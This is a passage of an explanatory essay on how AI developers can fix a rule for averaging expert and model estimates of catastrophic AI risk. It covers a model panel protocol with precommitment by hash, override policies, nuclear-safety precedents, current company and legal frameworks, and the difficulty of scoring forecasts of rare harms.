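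"Indistinguishable" means only that the test couldn't detect a difference. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would often produce a gap at least that large by chance. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with today's models. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

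In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Superforecasters normally rely on discussion and updating, but those in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The criticism is fair, although the company has an interest in the outcome.

In other contests, AI systems have improved relative to human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat the bots in four consecutive quarterly contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, up to the second quarter of 2025. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in early September 2026. Language models now seem accurate enough to consult on ordinary forecasting questions.

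AIRO's questions are unusual, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the institute, lists several kinds of question on which the models' skill is unproven, including forecasts decades ahead and conditional forecasts, which estimate what would follow if something else happened. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. AIRO uses conditional forecasts to estimate how much faster AI progress would raise the risk. Its models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rise by a factor of 1.42 when they are conditional on faster progress than the models predict, but this factor deserves less trust than the models' record on ordinary questions would suggest.

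*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by two critics of such forecasts, goes further. It argues that estimates of existential risk do not come from any validated model or method, and that numbers make vague intuitions look rigorous. The objection applies to all four panels, but it isn't a rejection of expert surveys, since one of the two critics advises LEAP and values its work. It is strongest against absolute figures, such as 0.3% or 6%. Comparisons within a panel are less vulnerable, because a bias that scales all its answers by the same factor would not change the ratio between them.

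Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's questions about smaller harms. People can observe whether those harms happen, and the results may reveal something about the larger risks. If the models proved badly wrong about losses of a billion dollars, there would be little reason to trust them about the deaths of 800 million people. Accurate estimates of the smaller losses would be weaker evidence, because the largest disasters may have different causes.

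### Why four models may count as one

AIRO's four models are unlikely to make independent errors, which makes them less useful as a panel. Two companies trained all of them, on text that probably overlaps heavily. The models learned from the same published arguments about AI risk, and they search the same web for news. If those sources exaggerate or understate the danger, all four forecasts will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the mean of the four forecasts has 85% of the variance of a single forecast, by the formula given earlier.

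Forecasts can also become alike because the models copy the same source. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that when GPT-4.5 received prediction-market prices with its questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Four models that copy the same source provide only one opinion, even though copying a good source is a sensible way to forecast.

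Scalable Delphi is more prone to this problem because a single model plays every persona on a panel. A persona can make the model consider an insurer's concerns as well as a hacker's, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Using different base models would probably make the estimates more independent than writing more personas would, and models from different developers would be better still.

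Close agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, as it is between colleagues. AIRO's forecasts for 2050 differ by only a factor of five, far less than human estimates of AI risk often do, but the models may agree only because they were trained on the same text.

Humans may also share errors with models. Astral Codex Ten reports that both have underestimated AI progress year after year. Earlier in the summer of 2026, for example, top forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at only 5%. The Millennium Problems are a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The underestimates may be one large mistake, since progress in different parts of AI is connected. If the same mistake lowers forecasts of AI catastrophe, adding models to a human panel won't correct it.

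### Pooling human and model estimates

The AIRO and LEAP questions are similar enough that the estimates could reasonably be combined. AIRO's estimates are about 1.6 times LEAP's for 2030 and three times LEAP's for 2050. The simple average of the two 2050 estimates is 4%.

It is difficult to decide how much weight the models should get. Suppose 100 experts have a mean estimate of 2%, and the organisers add AIRO's four models as ordinary members. The combined mean rises only to 2.1%. If the organisers instead run each model 25 times and count every run as a member, the mean rises to 3.6%. With a threshold of 3%, the number of runs would determine whether the mean exceeds it. A company that wanted a lower figure could add 100 runs of whichever model gave the lowest estimate.

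Pooling could also count some opinions twice. AIRO's models can find LEAP's published estimates when they search the web, and may adjust their forecasts towards them. If they do, their agreement with the experts would come partly from the experts' own answers, and averaging the two would make the result look better supported than it is.

For a severe harm with no record of outcomes, organisers should report the human and model estimates side by side. The Forecasting Research Institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to questioning people. An average of 4% would hide the fact that the models' estimate of the risk by 2050 is three times the experts'. Readers who see both figures can ask what either group has overlooked.

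Pooling human and model estimates makes more sense for quantities that organisers can soon check, such as the number of software flaws that attackers exploit in a quarter. The organisers can then test whether adding the models' estimates makes the human average more accurate. Before the next round, they can set one total weight for all the models, so that extra runs don't give the models extra influence.

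## Writing the rule down and making it binding

The organisers of a panel should write its rule in enough detail that two strangers applying it to the same answers would report the same number. The protocol below does this for the five-member System X panel. It fits on one page, except for the question, which goes in an annex.

> **System X risk panel: protocol**
>
> 1. **Question.** The panel answers the question in the annex, word for word. Nobody changes it after the first member receives it.
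> 2. **Panel.** The attached list names the five members, with their employers and financial interests, and one reserve.
> 3. **Formula.** The result is the arithmetic mean of the members' second-round best guesses, all weighted equally. The custodian removes no answers and makes no adjustments.
> 4. **Rounding.** The custodian compares the unrounded mean with the threshold.
> 5. **Missing answers.** If a member gives no second-round answer, their first-round answer counts. If a member gives neither, the reserve's answer counts instead. If there are fewer than five answers, there is no result, and the company holds System X back until a new round.
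> 6. **Withdrawals.** A member may withdraw before giving a first answer. After that, the answer counts, but the member may ask to stay anonymous.
> 7. **Follow-up questions.** Outside the group discussion, the facilitator may ask a question about the answers only if every member is asked it in the same words.
> 8. **Threshold and action.** If the result is 5% or more, the company does not release System X. It may ask for a new round only after it has changed the safeguards.
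> 9. **Custody.** Members send their answers to a named custodian outside the company. The custodian calculates the result, sends it to the company and the members at the same time, and keeps the answers for ten years.
> 10. **Overrides.** The company may use a higher number if it publishes its reasons. It may use a lower one only if a named outside reviewer also agrees in writing.
> 11. **Publication.** Within 30 days of the result, the company publishes this protocol, the answers without names, the result, any override and its decision.
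> 12. **Changes.** Any change to this protocol applies from the next round.

### What the clauses prevent

Fixing the question and the panel stops the company from rewording the question or changing the panel's members once it has some idea of the answers. The formula has to be this exact because the IDEA protocol produces six numbers per expert, three in each round, so "the average of the panel's estimates" could refer to several different averages.

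Rounding can change the decision when the mean is close to the threshold. A mean of 4.96% is below 5%, but a company that rounds to one decimal place first will get 5.0% and hold the system back. The words "or more" also matter, because the mean can equal the threshold. For example, answers of 1%, 2%, 2%, 10% and 10% have a mean of exactly 5%.

A single missing answer can reverse the decision. If the expert who would have answered 40% falls ill, the mean of the other four is 3.15% and the company releases the system. Using that expert's first-round answer usually solves the problem. Using a reserve expert's answer is less reliable, because a reserve who answers 2% would also bring the mean below 5%. But the organisers chose the reserve before anyone answered, and the reserve answers both rounds alongside the members, so nobody can choose a replacement based on their views. If there are too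 few answers, the company has to wait, since otherwise it would benefit from experts failing to answer.

The rule on withdrawals protects the expert with the highest answer from pressure to leave. Universities usually let research participants withdraw their data, so the organisers should explain the rule before anyone agrees to join.

Anthropic followed up on only the worrying answers in its staff survey, which shows why the facilitator should question everyone or no one. The facilitator can usefully ask every expert to confirm their own answer, shown as a percentage and as "1 in N". If the fifth expert had typed 40% instead of 0.4%, correcting the mistake would lower the mean from 10.5% to 2.6%. The check would be just as likely to catch someone who had typed 0.4% instead of 40%.

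The limit on new rounds stops the company from repeating the survey until it gets the answer it wants. If each panel has a 30% chance of producing a mean below 5%, the chance that at least one of three separate panels does so is 66% (1 − 0.7³).

An outside custodian makes it harder to abandon a round quietly. If employees saw the answers first, they could cancel the exercise and say it had never finished. The company can pay the custodian, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar separation of roles for regulation as a whole, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the result with a threshold set beforehand.

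### Proving that the rule came first

A copy of the averaging rule in a public registry run by someone else is better evidence of the rule's date than a copy on the company's own website, which proves little because the company can edit the page. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could also leave a dated copy with a regulator by putting the rule in their safety framework. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires them to give the EU's AI Office the full framework within five business days of confirming it, and to log every update with a version number and a date.

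If a company can't publish the protocol straight away, perhaps because the question describes an unreleased product, it can publish a cryptographic hash of it instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. With SHA-256, a common standard, the string has 64 characters, and for a file containing only the letters "abc" it begins ba7816bf. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

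The procedure takes a few minutes:

1. The custodian adds a long random string to the end of the finished protocol and saves the file.
2. The custodian calculates the hash and publishes it in a registry, before any member receives the question.
3. After the round, the company publishes the file.
4. Anyone can calculate the file's hash and check that it matches the published one.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, a reader who knew the rest of the protocol could hash it once with "mean" and once with "median" and see which result matched the published hash.

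A published hash can prove that a file existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A company could write one protocol that uses the mean and another that uses the median, publish the two hashes in different places, and later reveal whichever file gave the result it preferred. To prevent this, the custodian can include the hash in each panel member's invitation, so that all five know which file the company has committed to.

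When the company can publish the protocol itself, that is still better than publishing only its hash, because critics can point out a bad threshold or a leading question while there is time to fix it.

### Why people resist averages and formulas

Even a sensible rule will meet resistance, partly because people underestimate averages. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) found that many people think an average of two judges' estimates is only as accurate as the typical judge. This is true if both judges err in the same direction, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose that criminals will launch 50 attacks, and one expert predicts 30 while another predicts 60. Their errors are 20 and 10, or 15 on average, but the mean of their predictions is 45, which is off by 5. An executive who doesn't see this will prefer to find the "right" expert instead of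 averaging.

People also lose faith in a formula once they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing between relying on it and relying on a human. Those who had watched were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

A panel on rare harms is especially likely to face this reaction. If the panel is perfectly calibrated, about nine in ten of the harms it rates at 10.5% will not happen. Staff who remember the delayed launch may count each of these as a false alarm.

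The same three researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test and could use either their own predictions or a model's. Many more chose the model if they could adjust its predictions, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. A limit of two percentile points on adjustments made the model about as attractive as a limit of ten, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't need much.

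A risk panel could copy this by letting the chair move the result by up to half a percentage point. That would be harmless if the result was 10.5%, but it would give the chair the final say whenever the mean fell between 4.5% and 5.5%, which is when the company has most to gain from an adjustment. A safer way to give the chair some control is to count their private estimate as a sixth answer, as suggested earlier. The result can then move by no more than a sixth of the gap between the chair's answer and the panel's mean. This may not satisfy people as well, because participants in the experiments adjusted the model's prediction after seeing it. They were also predicting students' test scores, a much less emotional subject than the fate of a product.

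### Three ways to treat overrides

Suppose the result is 10.5% and the company wants to use a lower number. It may have a good reason, such as a typing error that the expert confirmed by mistake, or it may simply want to release the system. Different policies on overrides handle the two cases as follows:

| Policy | One expert meant 0.4%, not 40% | The company just wants to release |
|---|---|---|
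| Ban | The company holds back, although the corrected mean is 2.6% | The company holds back |
| Logged override with reasons | The company releases | The company releases if it is willing to publish a weak reason |
| Override with outside consent | The company releases once the reviewer agrees | The reviewer should refuse |

A ban is the easiest policy to check. But people break strict rules for sensible reasons, and each breach makes the next one easier. In a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that the delay had improved their quality. It concluded that its rules needed more flexibility. A company can also evade a ban without breaking it, for example by not convening the panel.

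Logging an override keeps the formula's result on the record, but writing a reason takes almost no effort, and a company about to launch a product will usually find one. The log becomes more useful as overrides accumulate. If a company overrides six results and lowers the number every time, the pattern is unlikely to be chance, since six coin tosses all land heads only 1.6% of the time.

Requiring an outside reviewer's consent is the strongest protection against overriding the rule for convenience, provided the reviewer is free to refuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists usable conditions for outside reviewers, although it applies them to reviews of its risk reports, not to overrides. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewer should also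 not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success.

The model protocol requires consent only for overrides that lower the estimate, because the company profits only from those. The protocol could also limit the acceptable reasons for any override to a misread question, a typing error, or important evidence that appeared after the experts answered. This would rule out the small adjustments that reduced accuracy in the studies of sales forecasts.

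Whatever the policy, the company should publish the formula's result next to the number it used.

### Changing the rule between rounds

Some rules should be changed, and the clause on changes applies a new formula only to later rounds, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did.

AI companies revise their safety policies often. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. According to the changelog, three of those four revisions changed or redefined a capability threshold. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record what changed, but it does not promise to wait before a change takes effect. Nothing in the policy would prevent Anthropic from changing a threshold after learning that a model was about to cross it.

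There are reasonable arguments for this flexibility. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model had reached a threshold. It reasoned that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

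Anthropic's argument is reasonable for tests, because a test that was hard for last year's model may be easy for this year's. It is much weaker for an averaging formula. The mean of five numbers doesn't go out of date when AI improves, and experts can take new evidence into account in their answers. A company can therefore fix its formula while keeping its choice of tests flexible.

### Precedents from nuclear safety

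Nuclear regulators have combined experts' estimates for decades. In *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed five American power plants. Some of the quantities it needed were in dispute, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. The organisers trained experts in probability, questioned them separately, and averaged their distributions with equal weights. They had adopted this more formal procedure after reviewers criticised the handling of expert judgement in a 1987 draft.

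This precedent shows that a regulator can accept an equal-weight average in a study with very high stakes. Severe accidents are too rare to test whether the averages were accurate. The averages were also among many inputs to a large model, so the formula chosen for one quantity did not decide whether a plant could operate.

The volcanic-hazard study for Yucca Mountain, Nevada, is closer to the System X panel because it had a threshold. The US Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste there, and in 1996 ten experts estimated the chance that molten rock would break into the repository. The organisers used workshops and field trips to make sure all ten knew the same data, then weighted their estimates equally. The mean was about 1.5 in 100 million per year. Federal rules let analysts ignore any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, which is about 1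 in 100 million per year.

The mean was just above the cut-off, so volcanic activity stayed in the safety assessment. The combined distribution's 5th and 95th percentiles were roughly 0.05 and 5 in 100 million, so a formula that gave less influence to high estimates could have led to the opposite conclusion. That is a strong argument for choosing the formula beforehand. But the organisers also put great effort into making the experts equally well informed, so that equal weights would be justified.

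The guidance on earthquake hazards is the main precedent against a purely mechanical rule. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute separately studied earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the eastern United States and reached very different results for the same sites. Much of the gap came from how they used their experts. At many sites, one expert's model of ground shaking dominated Livermore's mean estimate.

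In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, which advised organisers to rely more on structured judgement than on a formula. In its most elaborate procedure, a "technical facilitator/integrator" leads the experts' debate and tries to create conditions in which weighting the experts equally is fair. The integrator may use unequal weights if equal ones would misrepresent the range of informed opinion. Peer reviewers watch the whole process, and the integrator has to defend the result.

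SSHAC's concern about a dominant outlier applies to the System X panel, where the 40% answer accounts for about three-quarters of the mean. A good integrator would ask the expert who gave that answer to explain it, as the facilitator already does in an IDEA discussion.

Copying the integrator's discretion without the safeguards around it would be risky for an AI company. A SSHAC study can take years and has reviewers who follow every step, while a company may have a few weeks before a launch and an integrator on its own payroll. SSHAC's integrator also has a subtler task than the company, which only has to compare one number with 5%, because the integrator tries to describe the full range of expert opinion for engineers to use. If a company can run a full SSHAC process with outside reviewers, discretion may well improve the estimate, but otherwise the fixed rule is safer.

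### What company policies and laws require

None of the main policies and laws tells a company how to combine experts' estimates:

| Text | Probability required? | Combining rule | Outside check | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, but a description in words will do | None | Independent evaluators, with exemptions | The EU's AI Office, through the AI Act |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | No | None | Yearly review of procedure, and review of some risk reports | Anthropic's executives, board and trust |
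| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | No | None | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI's leadership and board |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None reported | None reported | External auditor | Nobody |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | None | The company must describe how it uses outside assessors | California's attorney general |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a number. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, but the European Commission accepts estimates as loose as "probability: unlikely". The code lists expert panels as a possible source of evidence. When companies estimate how soon they will build a more dangerous model, they may also use aggregate forecasts and surveys. A company could therefore use a fixed averaging rule under the code, but it doesn't have to.

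The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in the assessment and considers how accurate similar assessments were in the past. For a panel, this could mean setting the trigger below the risk the company considers acceptable. A company that would accept a 5% risk might hold a system back at 3%.

Outside evaluators must test the models, but a company may skip this step if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or if it can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

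Anthropic's policy requires an overall assessment of risk but no probability. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report states its main claims in words such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which nobody can average or compare with a percentage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

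Under the policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. A fixed rule would suit this review well, because the reviewer can't easily judge whether an executive weighed the evidence wisely but could check in an afternoon whether the company had calculated a mean correctly and acted on it.

Anthropic's practice has changed since early October 2026, though version 3.4 dates from July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that month that Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes and can request redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as user data and model architecture. These terms are a clear improvement on the veto Anthropic held over METR's earlier review, and a panel's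 custodian should ask for them.

On 5 November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing's explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic had put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

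Both documents can be right, as Zinner points out, but together they leave an important duty unclear. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, outsiders can't easily tell whether the duty applies. A threshold clause should therefore name the exact finding that triggers the action, as "a result of 5% or more" does.

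OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, not for the probability of harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would let third parties evaluate its models.

Six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to the embedded evaluators his company has adopted.

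Stronger American rules were still proposals that autumn. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described a draft that would let the government ask a judge to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and companies could pay them only if the fee did not depend on the outcome. But the reported wording gives no probability, so one expert might call a 4% risk foreseeable and imminent while another would not. Amodei's own November proposals go further. They would make risk assessments mandatory and let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

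California's Senate Bill 53 offers a more immediate way to make a rule binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require an averaging rule, but a company that puts one in its framework is legally required to apply it. The company can still change the framework, and it has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new version with its reasons. It could therefore see a result of 10.5%, switch to the median, and publish its reasons a month later. To prevent this, the framework must also include the clause that delays any change until the next round.

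## Testing the panel's record and reporting its number

If the System X panel reports 10.5%, the company holds the system back, and nobody finds out whether 10.5% was too high, because the question was about what would happen after a release. The company releases only systems that the panel rates below 5%, so the panel's record will consist of low estimates, which are the hardest kind to test.

### How little a clean record proves

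Suppose a panel gives 1% to each of 100 independent harms. If 1% is right, the chance that none of them happens is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the true rate is 3%, that chance is still 5%.

| True rate | Chance that none of 100 harms happens | Harm-free questions needed to rule out this rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 3% | 5% | 99 |

If 100 questions resolve without a harm, a reader can be fairly sure that the true rate isn't above 3%, but can't tell whether the panel should have estimated 0.1% instead of 1%.

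These figures assume that the harms are independent. If all 100 had a single cause, so that either all of them happened or none did, a true rate of 3% would mean a 97% chance that none happened. AI harms are probably partly correlated, since one jump in hacking ability would make many of them more likely at once.

### What the logarithmic score adds and costs

The logarithmic score described earlier separates forecasts of 0.1% and 1% much more clearly than the Brier score does (lower is better for both):

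| | Brier, 0.1% | Brier, 1% | Logarithmic, 0.1% | Logarithmic, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm does not happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0101 |
| Harm happens | 0.998 | 0.980 | 6.91 | 4.61 |

On an ordinary question, raising a forecast from 60% to 61% for an event that then occurs improves the Brier score 80 times as much as choosing 0.1% over 1% for a harm that doesn't happen. Under the logarithmic score, the improvement is less than twice as large. In a record that mixes rare and ordinary questions, the rare ones therefore hardly affect the Brier score.

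Even the logarithmic score may not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster will score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

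Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about events that aren't rare, and luck on those questions hides the difference between the forecasters. Members of a panel can answer the same questions. If one member gives 0.1% to each of 300 independent harms, another gives 1%, and 0.1% is right, the first gets the better score about 96% of the time. This holds for both scores because only the number of harms that occur varies. But 300 independent questions about severe harms is far more than a company's panel will ever see resolved.

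Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for extinction questions because it is sensitive at low probabilities. But a forecaster who answers 0% for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score that no later forecast can offset. Organisers can mostly avoid this by scoring the panel's mean, which is zero only if every member answers zero.

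Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the harsh penalty for low answers pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. An expert who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right does best by reporting the average, 0.505%, which is about 50 times the lower figure but only about half the higher one. But the same answer is best under the Brier score, and a company needs that figure to calculate an expected loss.

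### Tests that give results sooner

Organisers can get some evidence of the panel's accuracy within months by asking it about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on the institute's LEAP panel expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Benchmark results had also exceeded most forecasters' expectations in an earlier round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

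A panel with that record probably expects AI to improve too slowly, and its estimates of harm may be too low for the same reason. But they may instead be too high if its members overrate how much damage a more capable system would do, and no benchmark can show whether they do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

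Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. They warn that a question's wording can make such forecasts nearly worthless. Over 1,300 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but only because the question defines parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

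The most useful near-term questions are those whose answers would change the long-run estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports 75 such questions, drawn from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Karger and colleagues propose a way to rank them. Forecasters estimate the risk twice, once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no. The organisers then divide the gap between the two averages by the typical spread of estimates within each case. If the averages are 20% and 8%, and the standard deviation is 6 points in both cases, the score is 2. A question about who will win a baseball championship would score close to zero.

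Conditional estimates like these also allow a check that doesn't require an outcome. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a Metaculus employee, describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and the worried person gives it an 80% chance. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand, and the worried person would raise theirs to 10.2%.

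The worried person's numbers are consistent, and imply a drop to 9.2% if there is no attack. The sceptic's are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Organisers can find such contradictions on the day they collect the answers. Once they know whether the attack happened, they can also check whether each member's estimate moves to the figure that member announced. But a member whose risk estimates are all ten times too high can pass both checks.

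The same limit applies to consistency across dates and wordings. Karger and colleagues warn that people may rate a war within three years as less likely than a war in one particular year of the three. Groups make such mistakes too. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports prediction markets that gave a 56% chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance of it killing at least 1,000. Those figures can't both be right, though fewer than 15 people had traded in each market. A panel could ask for the chance that System X contributes to a billion-dollar attack and, some weeks later, for the chance that it doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%.

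Changing the forecast's date can also show what a disagreement is about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 sceptical and concerned forecasters disagreed widely about the risk this century. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates of severe harm were 30% and 40%, so they disagreed more about timing than about whether AI is dangerous.

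Smaller incidents offer a more direct test, because they are the same kind of event as the harm in question. If the panel expects 20 AI-assisted attacks a year that each cause more than $10 million of damage, and investigators count 40, the panel has clearly underestimated how common such attacks are. Estimating the risk of a billion-dollar attack from the count is much harder, because the result depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as damage increases. At a rate of 20 attacks a year above $10 million, the chance of at least one above $1 billion in a year is 18% if each tenfold increase in damage makes attacks ten times rarer, but 2% if it makes them 30 times rarer.

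Narayanan and Kapoor note that astronomers can extrapolate this way for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For AI, titotal objects in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology, not the future systems people fear.

Organisers can also ask the same people the same question again. LEAP did this after nine months, asking where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of important technologies. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down. The experts' mean rose by only 0.2 of a level because many of the individual changes cancelled out, which is a point in favour of averaging. But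 some people may have changed their answers because of AI news in those nine months, so nobody can tell how much of the movement was random. Organisers who want to measure randomness should ask again after two or three weeks, before much has changed. Stable answers would show that the members have settled opinions, which may still be wrong.

Karger and colleagues suggest another source of quick feedback, called reciprocal scoring. Two teams of skilled forecasters each predict the other team's median answer, and the organisers can score them immediately. In earlier work on shorter-run questions, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as those from people predicting the events themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters with little evidence may guess that the other team will repeat the last published median. Agreement between the teams would then reflect a shared starting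 point.

### Signs that a panel is failing

Some faults are visible in the answers themselves, although each may have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers bunch at 1%, 5% and 10% | Count them over many questions | People round their answers, though rounding 4% up to 5% crosses the threshold |
| One member drives the mean | Recalculate it without each member in turn | That member has noticed something the others missed |
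| A member gives the same answer for one year and for ten | Ask for both | They expect defences to catch up within a year |
| Estimates converge between rounds but the written reasons don't change | Compare both sets of reasons | The discussion cleared up a misreading |
| Every surprise is in the same direction | Keep a list of resolved near-term questions | One development explains all of them |

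The System X panel shows the second sign. Removing the 40% answer brings its mean below the 10% threshold, but removing any one of the other four does not. The company should still follow the rule it committed to, but readers need to know that one person's answer decided the result.

### Reporting the five estimates

A one-page report can give readers what they need to judge the number. The reasons in this one are invented:

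> The System X risk panel's combined estimate is 10.5%, or about 1 in 10. This is the equal-weight mean, as the protocol requires. It is above the 5% threshold, so the company will not release System X. The five estimates were 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Their median (2%) and geometric mean of odds (2.3%) are both below the threshold, but they do not affect the decision. Without the highest estimate, the mean would be 3.15%. The member who answered 0.1% expects System X to make small attacks cheaper, but thinks that very large ones depend on luck and on access that criminals rarely get. This member would answer 3% if a criminal group used AI to break into a major software supplier. The member who answered 40% expects criminals to defeat the safeguards within weeks and to find a flaw in software that thousands of companies share. This member would answer 10% if the safeguards withstood six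 months of outside testing. The panel has no track record of forecasting harms this large. Its answers to near-term questions are in the annex.

The organisers should name the two comparison formulas in the protocol. Otherwise the company could pick two that make the result look like a fluke, as the median and the geometric mean do here, or two that seem to confirm it. The organisers should also avoid calling "0.1% to 40%" a margin of error, since all five experts could be wrong in the same direction.

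The reasons matter because critics can check them, whereas they can't refute a bare estimate such as 40%. A security researcher, for example, can test whether the safeguards hold. On a panel of five named people, a distinctive argument may reveal who made it, so the custodian should paraphrase the reasons and let each member approve the wording.

The report also explains what the number means for the decision, because readers interpret bare percentages very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would have used that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

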